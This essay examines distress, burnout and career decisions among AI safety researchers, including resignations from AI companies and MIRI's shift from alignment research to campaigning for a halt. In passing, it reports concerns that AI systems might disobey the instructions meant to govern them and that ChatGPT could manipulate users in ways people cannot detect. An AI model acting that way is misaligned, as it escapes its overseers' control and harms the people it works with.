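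People who worry about AI often follow every new model release and forecast. They may believe that facing frightening news will toughen them, because exposure to a feared thing usually reduces fear. Greenberg gave the example of a friend who flies regularly but remains terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who do this. Similarly, a person who reads AI news every hour may come to feel that the checking keeps disaster away.

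Rodriguez pointed out that the comparison has a limit, because flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. But she argued that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of alarming articles remind readers of a danger they already know about. To avoid this, he uses a service that sends him one news story a day. A researcher who needs to know about new models could choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest.

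This advice is harder for staff at the AI Security Institute to follow. Their job is to examine each new model before release, so they stay alert out of duty as well as habit.

### Isolation inside and outside the field

Loneliness affected about a third of Greenberg's respondents. The psychotherapist's alienated client worked far from the main centres of AI safety and found at his aunt's birthday party that his relatives were only mildly curious about alignment. People in the San Francisco Bay Area can have the opposite problem. They may work, eat and live with others in the field, so they still hear about AI over dinner. A participant in a summer 2026 residency there arrived planning a major life change to work on AI safety, burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. A fellow participant thought the burnout came partly from the workload and partly from the person's existing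 trouble separating work from private life, which being among colleagues all day made worse.

Disagreements within the field can also strain friendships. The therapists told Rodriguez that some patients could no longer relate well to close friends who disagreed with them about timelines or about working at a company such as OpenAI. Such disagreements are hard to keep out of a friendship when each person thinks the other may be helping to cause a catastrophe.

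A coach who works with people in AI safety said that clients may have to spend most of a therapy session explaining why they are worried before they can talk about how the worry affects them. Friends often quickly reassure them that somebody must have the problem under control. The coach compared the resulting distress to "pre-traumatic stress", a term from research on soldiers awaiting deployment, which other researchers later applied to climate scientists. The coach, who earns a living from helping AI safety workers, knew of no study of pre-traumatic stress among them, so for now this is only an analogy.

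### Ordinary working conditions

Young academics would recognize much of this. One reader of the August post used an AI model to help collect figures from surveys of PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, and argued that AI safety might simply have recreated a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had trouble | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
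| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% had such thoughts frequently |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

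The table's rows are based on different questions. Greenberg's respondents could report hopelessness without having clinical symptoms, so the 24% of PhD students with such symptoms may be worse off than his 29%. The table still shows that his results would not be surprising in a field with no connection to extinction. The reader who compiled it also warned that people working on AI risk may prefer to blame low morale on the importance of their work, because this is more flattering than blaming long hours and competition for status.

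Another reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that academics face low pay, little job security and too many PhDs competing for posts, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers have similar problems without these pressures, something else must be causing those problems, and the danger from AI is an obvious candidate.

The first reader replied that many people in AI safety do lack secure jobs. According to a 2025 estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, though this may miss a few thousand others. Training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many last only a few months, after which the fellow has to apply for an extension, a grant or a job. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine more advanced fellowships, 21.5% had also done another.

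MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and between 4% and 7% more recently. It tracked one group of 18 researchers after their funded extension ended. Five months later, about a third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, 17% (three people) worked at established organisations and another 17% (three people) were unemployed.

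These figures weaken the claim that AI safety workers are free of academics' problems. They don't show how much of the distress comes from insecure work, because nobody has published a comparison of people in permanent posts and people on fellowships. A better study would compare the two groups and ask both how likely they think AI doom is. If distress depended on job security rather than on those estimates, longer grants could do more good than advice about facing death.

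Poor management may also contribute to low morale. Several participants in the 2026 residency found that senior colleagues gave unclear instructions and forgot tasks that were not urgent. One participant suspected that a field preoccupied with emergencies rewards people who respond well to a crisis and undervalues reliable everyday work. Having to guess what a manager wants makes junior researchers unhappy regardless of the risk of extinction.

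The expectation of disaster can make such ordinary pressures worse. A rejected application hurts more when the applicant thinks the job was their chance to help prevent a catastrophe, and a short contract is harder to refuse when there may be only a few years left. One commenter pointed out that people change careers and work hard because they think a great deal is at stake and too few people are helping, and that the same belief makes them anxious. Employers who reduce the anxiety by making the work seem less important may also make people less dedicated.

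### When depression comes first

Distress may precede the belief in doom rather than follow it, since depression makes people's predictions more pessimistic, as Ruby noted. Someone who becomes depressed for unrelated reasons may judge their research more harshly, notice bad news about AI more than good news, and raise their estimate of the probability of doom. To them, it would feel as if the facts about AI had caused the depression.

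*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests two ways to tell whether a researcher's hopelessness comes from their views about AI or from something else. If most things seem pointless to them, including things unrelated to AI, the hopelessness is probably a symptom of depression. They can also compare when they formed their views with when they became depressed. A researcher who thought for years that alignment would probably fail, and was cheerful for most of that time, should look for another cause when they become depressed.

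Both checks are useful but can mislead. Severe grief about AI could spread to the rest of a person's life, since someone who expects to die soon has some reason to see less point in a pension or a ten-year project. The dates can mislead because a long-held belief may start to hurt only when something makes it vivid, as Pham's case suggests. One parent wrote that they had learned how serious the danger might be only after their second child was born. They could not stop feeling responsible for what the children might suffer, though they knew this was irrational. They did not work in AI safety and saw nothing they could do.

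Even if a one-time survey found a strong correlation between depression and high doom estimates, it would not show which caused the other. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly. Major news about AI would help them, because it can change many people's forecasts at once for reasons unrelated to their moods. Kokotajlo's relief when his timelines lengthened suggests that beliefs about AI can change a person's mood. A full study might well find effects in both directions, and each could reinforce the other.

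Greenberg's account of depression offers a way out of such a loop. He thinks depression tends to develop when people feel that they can do nothing of value, like an explorer trapped in a cave with enough food and water to survive but nothing worth doing. In behavioural activation, which he described as one of the most effective treatments, patients list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, then do it and compare. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. The treatment can lift a person's mood without first convincing them that life has meaning or changing their mind about AI. If their doom estimate then falls, depression was probably inflating it.

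### When fear motivates people

In a 1965 experiment on whether frightening people makes them act, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets urging them to get a tetanus vaccination, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the campus clinic and help in planning when to go. The more frightening booklets changed students' attitudes but did not make them more likely to get vaccinated. About 28% of the students who received the map and planning help got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those who didn't.

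Later theories explain this by separating the threat from perceived efficacy, a person's belief that a response would work and that they could carry it out. In the psychologist Kim Witte's version, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they also feel capable of dealing with it. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

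*Appealing to Fear* by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) is the largest review of such messages, combining 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was larger when the message also assured people that they could do what it recommended and that doing so would help, and when it asked for a single action rather than an ongoing one. The review found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired.

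Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The reviews differ partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

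A 2024 study of climate messages shows how large that difference can be. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One intervention, which presented frightening facts about climate change to provoke negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share information on social media more than any other. The researchers also gave participants a tedious task of searching through numbers, and had trees planted according to how much of it they completed. None of the 11 interventions increased effort on this task, and several reduced it.

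Alignment research is much closer to the tedious task than to sharing a post. The experiments suggest that a high doom estimate will motivate people who can see something useful to do but may paralyse those who can't. This fits the respondents whose anxiety fell once they began working. It may also explain why Yudkowsky's message discouraged the researcher Ladish had spoken to, since the message makes the threat seem greater and action seem less effective.

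The experiments apply only loosely to AI safety researchers, however. Most of the experiments gave members of the public a brief message about a danger with a known remedy, such as a vaccine. A researcher has usually thought about AI for years, has chosen the work and gets paid for it, and nobody can tell them which remedy will succeed. The experimenters measured effects over minutes or weeks, while burnout can take years to develop. They also couldn't make participants nearly certain that everyone would die. The finding that fear does not reliably backfire is therefore weak evidence about people who already hold that belief, especially as fear had the weakest effect on the kind of sustained effort that research requires.

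Efficacy also has to be real to be of much use. An organisation could keep its staff cheerful by giving them achievable tasks that do nothing for safety. Yudkowsky accused much of the field of choosing problems this way. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* avoids this difficulty by telling people to first assess honestly whether their work is likely to help, and to stop if it is too unlikely. For people whose work has a small chance of a very large benefit, it recommends choosing a project they enjoy for its own sake, so that the effort is not wholly wasted if it fails.

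### Support, and whether it works

Greenberg's team asked respondents what had helped them most. Therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family were the remedies most likely to be named by people who had tried them. Asked what they would tell someone like themselves entering the field, many recommended working at a sustainable pace, keeping friends outside the community, and acting on early signs such as poor sleep. The survey had no comparison group, and people who seek treatment when they feel worst often improve somewhat without it. There is good evidence that therapy and medication help with anxiety and depression in general, but few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder.

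Standard therapy methods may need adjustment. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, therapists often ask patients to weigh the evidence for a worry. Greenberg thinks this doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence about AI and concluded that the danger is real. The psychotherapist's second client felt more alone when her previous therapist treated her fear as irrational.

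Greenberg took another exercise from the psychologist David Burns, who asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel and to choose a setting. Rodriguez had said that intense fear seemed proportionate to the danger, but she knew at once that she would turn hers far down, though not to zero. Choosing a setting means deciding how much fear is useful, not how likely disaster is, so a pessimist can do it without becoming more optimistic.

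*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests picturing success for a few minutes each day, spending more time with hopeful people and asking hopeless friends to talk less about their hopelessness. This may well improve a person's mood, since despair can spread through a group. But it could also affect a researcher's judgement, because they will hear fewer arguments from pessimists and will have to make sure they still hear some.

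People disagree about whether the field needs more therapists. The August post said the existing directories had not been very useful and sought a list of clinicians who understood AI safety. A coach with nearly five years' experience replied that there was already plenty of capacity, with about 80 providers in one directory. Apart from conferences, this coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the effective altruism community and had taken on fewer than half. People in need may not be coming forward because they don't know about the services, feel guilty about taking the time, or doubt that a stranger will understand.

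Confidentiality may be another obstacle. Some safety researchers have signed non-disclosure agreements or handle information that could be dangerous if it spread, and one writer feared that these researchers could not discuss the source of their stress with an outside therapist. A reader questioned whether any company forbids this. The reader also objected to providing support within the community instead, because a group whose members are one another's colleagues, friends and counsellors can come to resemble a cult. An outside therapist may therefore be safer, even one who knows less about AI.

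Training programmes have begun employing community health managers, but they often have time only to respond to crises. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs CBT groups led by trained peers, planned to make AI safety workers one of its main audiences for a round starting in November 2026. A grant allows it to offer the groups for free. Its operations lead said that results from earlier participants, who came from the wider effective altruism community, suggested a possible gain of 4–8 productive hours a week. For someone working 40 hours, that would be a 10–20% increase, more than the August post's rough estimate of everything the field loses to poor mental health. The figure for productive hours comes from the programme's provider, and a trial that assigned some applicants to a waiting list would show how much of the gain is real.

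## Career choices: entering, staying and leaving

Researchers with similar doom estimates have made opposite career decisions. AI_WAIFU expected Yudkowsky's 2022 post to push people towards ineffective doomerism, but another commenter wrote that it had convinced them to try alignment work. That commenter may never have acted on this intention.

Pessimism can bring people into AI safety as well as drive them out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds considered even a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible. He wrote in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* that if he had been any less concerned about extinction, he would have finished his PhD, which he was enjoying, before moving from Australia to San Francisco to work at Anthropic. He also shut down a start-up he had founded, and said that without the existential risk he wouldn't be in AI at all.

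He often met people who had followed AI safety from a distance for years, until a result such as the language model GPT-3 convinced them it was time to get involved. They had also seen from these results how their own skills could be useful. This fits the experiments in which frightening messages worked best on people who could see something useful to do.

### Timelines and the length of training

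Hatfield-Dodds called the situation "both urgent and important". A doom estimate bears mainly on how important the work is, and timelines on how urgent it is. For a student deciding whether to spend five years on a PhD, timelines usually matter more. Suppose each year carries a 20% chance that any later work comes too late. The chance that the student finishes in time is:

(1 − 0.20)⁵ ≈ 0.33

If the yearly chance is only 5%, it is:

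(1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the yearly chance stays constant and the student does nothing useful during the PhD, the training cuts their expected working time to 33% or 77% of what it would have been, ignoring retirement. To be worth the delay, the PhD has to make each later year of work about three times as valuable in the first case and 1.3 times as valuable in the second. Many PhD students do useful research while training, which lowers both thresholds.

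This calculation doesn't use the student's estimate of the chance of doom. Two students who put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% and 90% would both calculate a 33% chance of finishing in time if they agreed on the 20% yearly figure. Someone who is nearly certain of doom but doesn't expect AGI before 2060 has time for a PhD.

Doom estimates matter more to the choice between alignment and another career, though a higher estimate doesn't always make alignment work less valuable. On Yudkowsky's logistic curve, an hour's work adds as much to the chance of survival when doom is 90% likely as when it is 10% likely, because the slope is 0.09 at both points. It adds far less only when doom is close to certain.

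The yearly figure is a guess, and recent forecasts have raised it. The AI Futures Project thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Someone who agrees, and who thinks work done after that would come too late, might use 50% a year. A student on a five-year course would then have a 3% chance of finishing in time.

### Leaving over extinction risk

Jacob Coxon is the clearest example of someone leaving a company because of the danger of extinction. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27, after four months there and about three years in the industry. In his resignation thread, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full, he accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what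 was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

Coxon worked on making models more capable, not on safety. His area was pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. He told NPR (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026) that he became concerned because he saw first-hand how fast the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely.

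He left because he feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen it do so, but added, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he believed his forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

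New York magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an article published on 5 October. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), he decided to resign after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. He had assumed that society would take AI seriously once superintelligence was close, but some of the people he spoke to no longer counted on regulation arriving in time and thought international cooperation even less likely. He planned to stop taking part and probably tell everyone why, but had no idea what he would do after that.

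The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that the researcher was leaving the industry altogether. He had never been a safety researcher, so the safety field did not lose one. He had not accepted failure either, although his exit looks like disengagement. In the thread, he called himself optimistic about coordination between companies and urged other researchers to demand different conditions. The post had more than 115 million views within days, and several heads of AI companies backed calls for a slowdown later that month.

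### Leaving for other reasons

News coverage often groups such resignations together. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a week, and noted that their exact reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote of several interconnected crises, so AI was only part of his concern. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

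Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI two days later and explained in a New York Times essay that she objected to the company's plans for advertising. CNN (2026) quotes her concern that ChatGPT could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". Someone with a doom estimate of 1% could resign for that reason. Sharma's letter might reflect a high estimate, but he didn't give one. Neither case is therefore good evidence of how pessimism about extinction affects careers.

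Others left because they objected to how their company worked. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). He joined Anthropic within weeks and continued his alignment research. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear power stations (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve major releases, according to Huxiu. He thought that releasing a product, finding its faults and then patching them would become too dangerous as the possible failures grew. He and his colleagues had been so busy with successive releases that they had little time to consider anything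 more fundamental.

The eight people in the New York interviews had similarly mixed motives. Some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, thought that discussions of safety focused on either present harms such as bias or the distant prospect of extinction, and neglected the economic disruption in between.

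Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on alignment, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left it too. According to Wu, OpenAI stressed AI's benefits and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and portrayed its competitors as irresponsible. He thought both companies used these accounts to justify building more powerful systems.

Most of the interviewees knew about the danger before they joined, and some joined because of it. They often lost trust in the companies later. A researcher can lose that trust without raising their estimate of the chance of doom, although they may raise it if their hopes depended on one company behaving well.

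Some people leave because they are fired. OpenAI dismissed three employees who then said it had punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Researchers also often change employers for ordinary reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Any count of people leaving over extinction risk has to allow for this turnover.

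Researchers who leave an AI company do not necessarily stop working on safety or resign themselves to failure. Fortune (2025) described an "exodus of safety researchers" from OpenAI, but several of the company's best-known former employees kept working to make AI safer. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, founded AVERI, an independent organisation meant to audit AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

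### The case for staying

Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and OpenAI before joining Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. His reply to Coxon's thread gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Newport quotes the full wording, in which Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

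Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, also endorsed much of what Coxon had written. He thought developers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but couldn't reliably align them. He described the plan, as far as there was one, as making AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align present systems. He wrote that he worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped it would make extinction less likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observes that such open agreement from current staff was new.

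Coxon left and Hubinger stayed partly because they had different jobs. If Coxon was right about the danger, his own research was adding to it. Hubinger's research is meant to reduce it, though it may also help Anthropic compete by improving its reputation and making its products more reliable. Two people with the same estimate of doom could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

Defenders of working at AI companies often argue that if one person refuses a job, somebody else will take it. This makes a capabilities researcher's departure less useful than it seems, but the same reasoning applies to safety researchers who stay. If an equally good candidate would have taken Hubinger's job, his staying adds little. The argument favours staying only when the person would be unusually hard to replace, or when the replacement would care less about safety.

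Joe Carlsmith gave the most detailed defence of joining an AI company when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in destroying it. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan for alignment that he could find, and this made him more pessimistic. He concluded that humanity would have to get lucky or get AI systems to solve the problem.

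He nevertheless took a job helping to write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He acknowledged a strong objection to this choice, that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, however well it is written. He answered that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions, that many cases fall between obedience and disobedience, and that his background as a philosopher suited him to the work.

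Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision to work there depended on it, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. Many critics mainly dispute this last point. They think safety staff make a dangerous company more respectable and help it to recruit, and so share responsibility for its harm.

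Some people also argue that restraining AI development should be the priority, and that outsiders can do this better because the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith supports restraint and thinks that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with present knowledge. But he argues that a pause mainly buys time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He admitted that joining Anthropic would further concentrate the field's talent there, and accepted this drawback.

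### Deciding when to leave

People who join a company to make it safer need some way to notice when they are no longer succeeding. Carlsmith set himself one fairly clear test. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI in his own name, except about his work there, and he said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted to do would be a strong reason to leave. He also hoped that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would admit it and leave, but he recognised that working at the company might change his views, which makes that hope harder to rely on.

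Former employees described several things that make leaving hard. Coxon told New York magazine that staying at a company was a way of coping with powerlessness, since people who watch the next model being trained feel a little safer. Staff at Anthropic called themselves "ants" and willingly moved to less prestigious work for the mission. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher who compared leaving to giving up one's nationality, because nobody would protect them afterwards.

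Money also affects these choices. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the writer Jasmine Sun said that lab employees expect rival companies to continue regardless of what they do themselves, think they can at least make the product safer, and want a financial stake in a future that AI will disrupt. The financial motive would lead people to stay even if the other two reasons were wrong. OpenAI told Kokotajlo that he could keep his shares only if he promised not to criticise the company. He refused to sign, but eventually kept the shares.

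Kokotajlo used the phrase "moral debt" for an argument he had heard at both OpenAI and Anthropic, that a company should gain power now to do good with it later. But there is always a rival to beat first, so the company can keep putting off the good it has promised. An employee who uses this argument should be able to say in advance what the company must do, and by when, for them to stay.

Employees can also use their position to oppose their managers. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo found that leaders listened attentively to everyone, agreed and then did nothing. Two years later, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) described a small group of leading researchers openly challenging executives and influencing company policy. The companies can't build better models without these researchers, so they have to take their objections seriously. The researchers' influence depends on their scarcity,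 and a junior safety researcher has much less of it. It could also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

### How many people stay in the field

MATS has reported that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. The figure counts against any idea that people flee the field in despair once they have studied the problem, but it can't show how pessimism affects them. Suppose a third of alumni have very high doom estimates and 60% of them stay, while 90% of the others do:

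⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 90% = 80%

The overall figure would be the same if pessimists were more likely to stay. To tell these possibilities apart, MATS would have to ask people for their doom estimates when they join and then follow them for several years.

The meaning of the figure also depends on how long ago people finished. Losing 20% over one year would be a high rate for a profession that people enter out of conviction, but over three years it would be only about 7% a year. Alumni who left the field may be less likely to answer a survey. "AI safety" can also include a job at a leading AI company, which critics of those companies might not count. People who stay may be doing less than before, and someone who has given up hope but needs the salary would still count as retained.

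The number of people entering the field is also a poor measure of pessimism. MATS now accepts a much smaller share of applicants than it did around 2024, so more people evidently want to join. But over the same period the field gained money, prestige and public attention, any of which could attract people who don't expect a catastrophe.

### Savings and children

Doom estimates can also affect decisions outside work. The Atlantic reported in August 2025 that Nate Soares did not put money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason. He expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on such savings, if people were still alive.

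Whether it is sensible not to save for retirement depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. For someone thirty years from retirement, a 50% chance that savings will be useless is equivalent to cutting their annual return by about 2.3 percentage points, which is a reason to save somewhat less. With a 95% chance, the equivalent loss is about 9.5 points a year, more than shares have usually earned after inflation, so a person with Soares's views has little financial reason to save for old age. But not saving would be the worse mistake, because he may be poor for decades if the world survives, whereas saving needlessly would only mean he had missed some spending.

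Believing that AI will transform the world can also lead people to save more. The employees Sun described wanted shares because they expected to need wealth once AI had replaced most work. Savings make it easier to resign on principle. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. A safety researcher who spends everything because they expect the world to end soon may find it harder to leave an employer they believe is hastening that outcome.

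Decisions about children don't follow doom estimates as closely. When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he wrote that thinking about where to raise a future family made him wonder whether humanity would survive that long. Ruby, who tried to keep in mind a survival chance of perhaps 3% or 5%, had recently become a parent. Unlike a pension, which is worth nothing until retirement, a child's life has value from the beginning, even if it is short. But parents who expect a catastrophe also expect their child to experience it.

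Timelines also complicate the decision about whether to have children. People who expect the danger to be over within five years, for better or worse, can often postpone the decision, but those who expect it to last twenty may never have children if they wait.

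## From technical research to campaigning for a halt

Organisations have also changed strategy as their leaders lost hope. MIRI is the best-documented case, because it publicly explained why it moved most of its effort from alignment research to persuading governments to halt advanced AI development.

MIRI had reversed itself before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 it mainly built communities interested in clear reasoning and existential risk. In 2013 it prioritized agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would pursue goals, and in 2017 it began a set of projects that needed more engineering. It kept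 much of this later work private to avoid speeding up dangerous research.

### The failure of the research programme

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing mainly on it. His reason was that he had become less hopeful about research, and he had no replacement ready. A MIRI employee later said the project had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

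MIRI began to scale back its alignment work. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to its December 2024 status report. Over those two years its staff looked for better plans, continued some smaller research and argued with other researchers in the published conversations. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and he published his "death with dignity" post a few months later.

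This was the closest MIRI came to resignation as an organisation. It cut its spending by 30%, largely because its leaders no longer believed in their main project, but they were still searching for a new one.

### Giving up on slowing AI too early

Neither MIRI nor most of the field had put much hope in slowing AI down. In December 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who later led the large survey of AI researchers, challenged this view in her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She mocked an attitude she had met for years among people who were ready to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness. They had spent over a decade finding out how hard that was, but still thought it unrealistic to ask others not to build the dangerous kind.

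Grace pointed out that societies have held back many technologies that somebody wanted, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. She also doubted that AI was an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains at the loser's expense, but if the first superintelligence kills everyone, the winner dies too and gains nothing by hurrying. She added that researchers could slow AI down without a worldwide ban, for example by avoiding the most dangerous projects or publishing less about them.

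The argument about arms races works only on people who think disaster is likely. A head of government who puts the chance at 5% may still prefer to race, so much depends on whether such people can be persuaded. Grace thought the field had assumed they couldn't be, and had made little effort to find out. The field was resigned only about this approach, and many who dismissed the idea were working hard on alignment.

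### The TIME article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban.

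He had become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about policy. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take another thirty years. He reported that many people outside the field reacted sensibly when they first heard about the danger, which had surprised him and his colleagues.

The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024). That December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom).

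### The new strategy

In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. He explained that MIRI's hope "in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined", while the "moderate success" of its public communications had made it more hopeful about that work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers needed few or no further breakthroughs to build AI that could destroy the world. Meanwhile Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, had begun to warn the public, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

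Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. Yudkowsky had recommended a similar attitude in 2022, but he had framed it as dying with dignity.

A simple formula shows why someone this pessimistic might prefer campaigning to research. Let *h* be the chance of a lasting worldwide halt, *a* the chance of survival if it happens and *b* the chance if it doesn't:

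P(survival) = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

Two people can agree completely about politics and still choose different work if they disagree about the chances of survival with and without a halt. A pessimist might put the chance of a halt (*h*) at 1%, the chance of survival with a halt (*a*) at 50% and the chance of survival without one (*b*) at 1%. A research project that doubles the odds of survival without a halt, which Yudkowsky would count as one dignity point, raises *b* to about 2% and the overall chance of survival by about one percentage point. A campaign achieves the same by raising *h* from 1% to 3%. An optimist might also put *h* at 1%, but *a* at 90% and *b* at 70%. Doubling the same odds then raises *b* to about 82%, and a campaign would have to raise *h* by about 61 percentage points to match it.

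The pessimist's conclusion depends on *a* being much larger than *b*, so it matters what people would do with the extra time. Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to use a halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people that this produced. One commenter replied that this technology seemed many decades away. Another feared that an enhanced human mind might itself destroy humanity by accident. If these critics are right, the halt would have to last much longer or would give a smaller benefit. MIRI does not want a permanent halt, because its leaders think never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

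### Why a year was not enough

In 2022, Yudkowsky forecast that restraint by DeepMind and Anthropic would gain only about a year, which seems to conflict with a strategy of buying time. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. If alignment needs thirty years, adding one year to those nine would help little.

However, the 2022 argument was about two companies stopping voluntarily. The TIME article proposed that governments stop everyone, which is why it discussed tracking chips and attacking data centres. Yudkowsky had always said that a complete worldwide halt would remove the deadline, but he changed his mind about whether it was worth pursuing. MIRI had previously had much more hope of a technical answer to the spread of AGI than of an international agreement, a ranking that Bourgon's announcement reversed.

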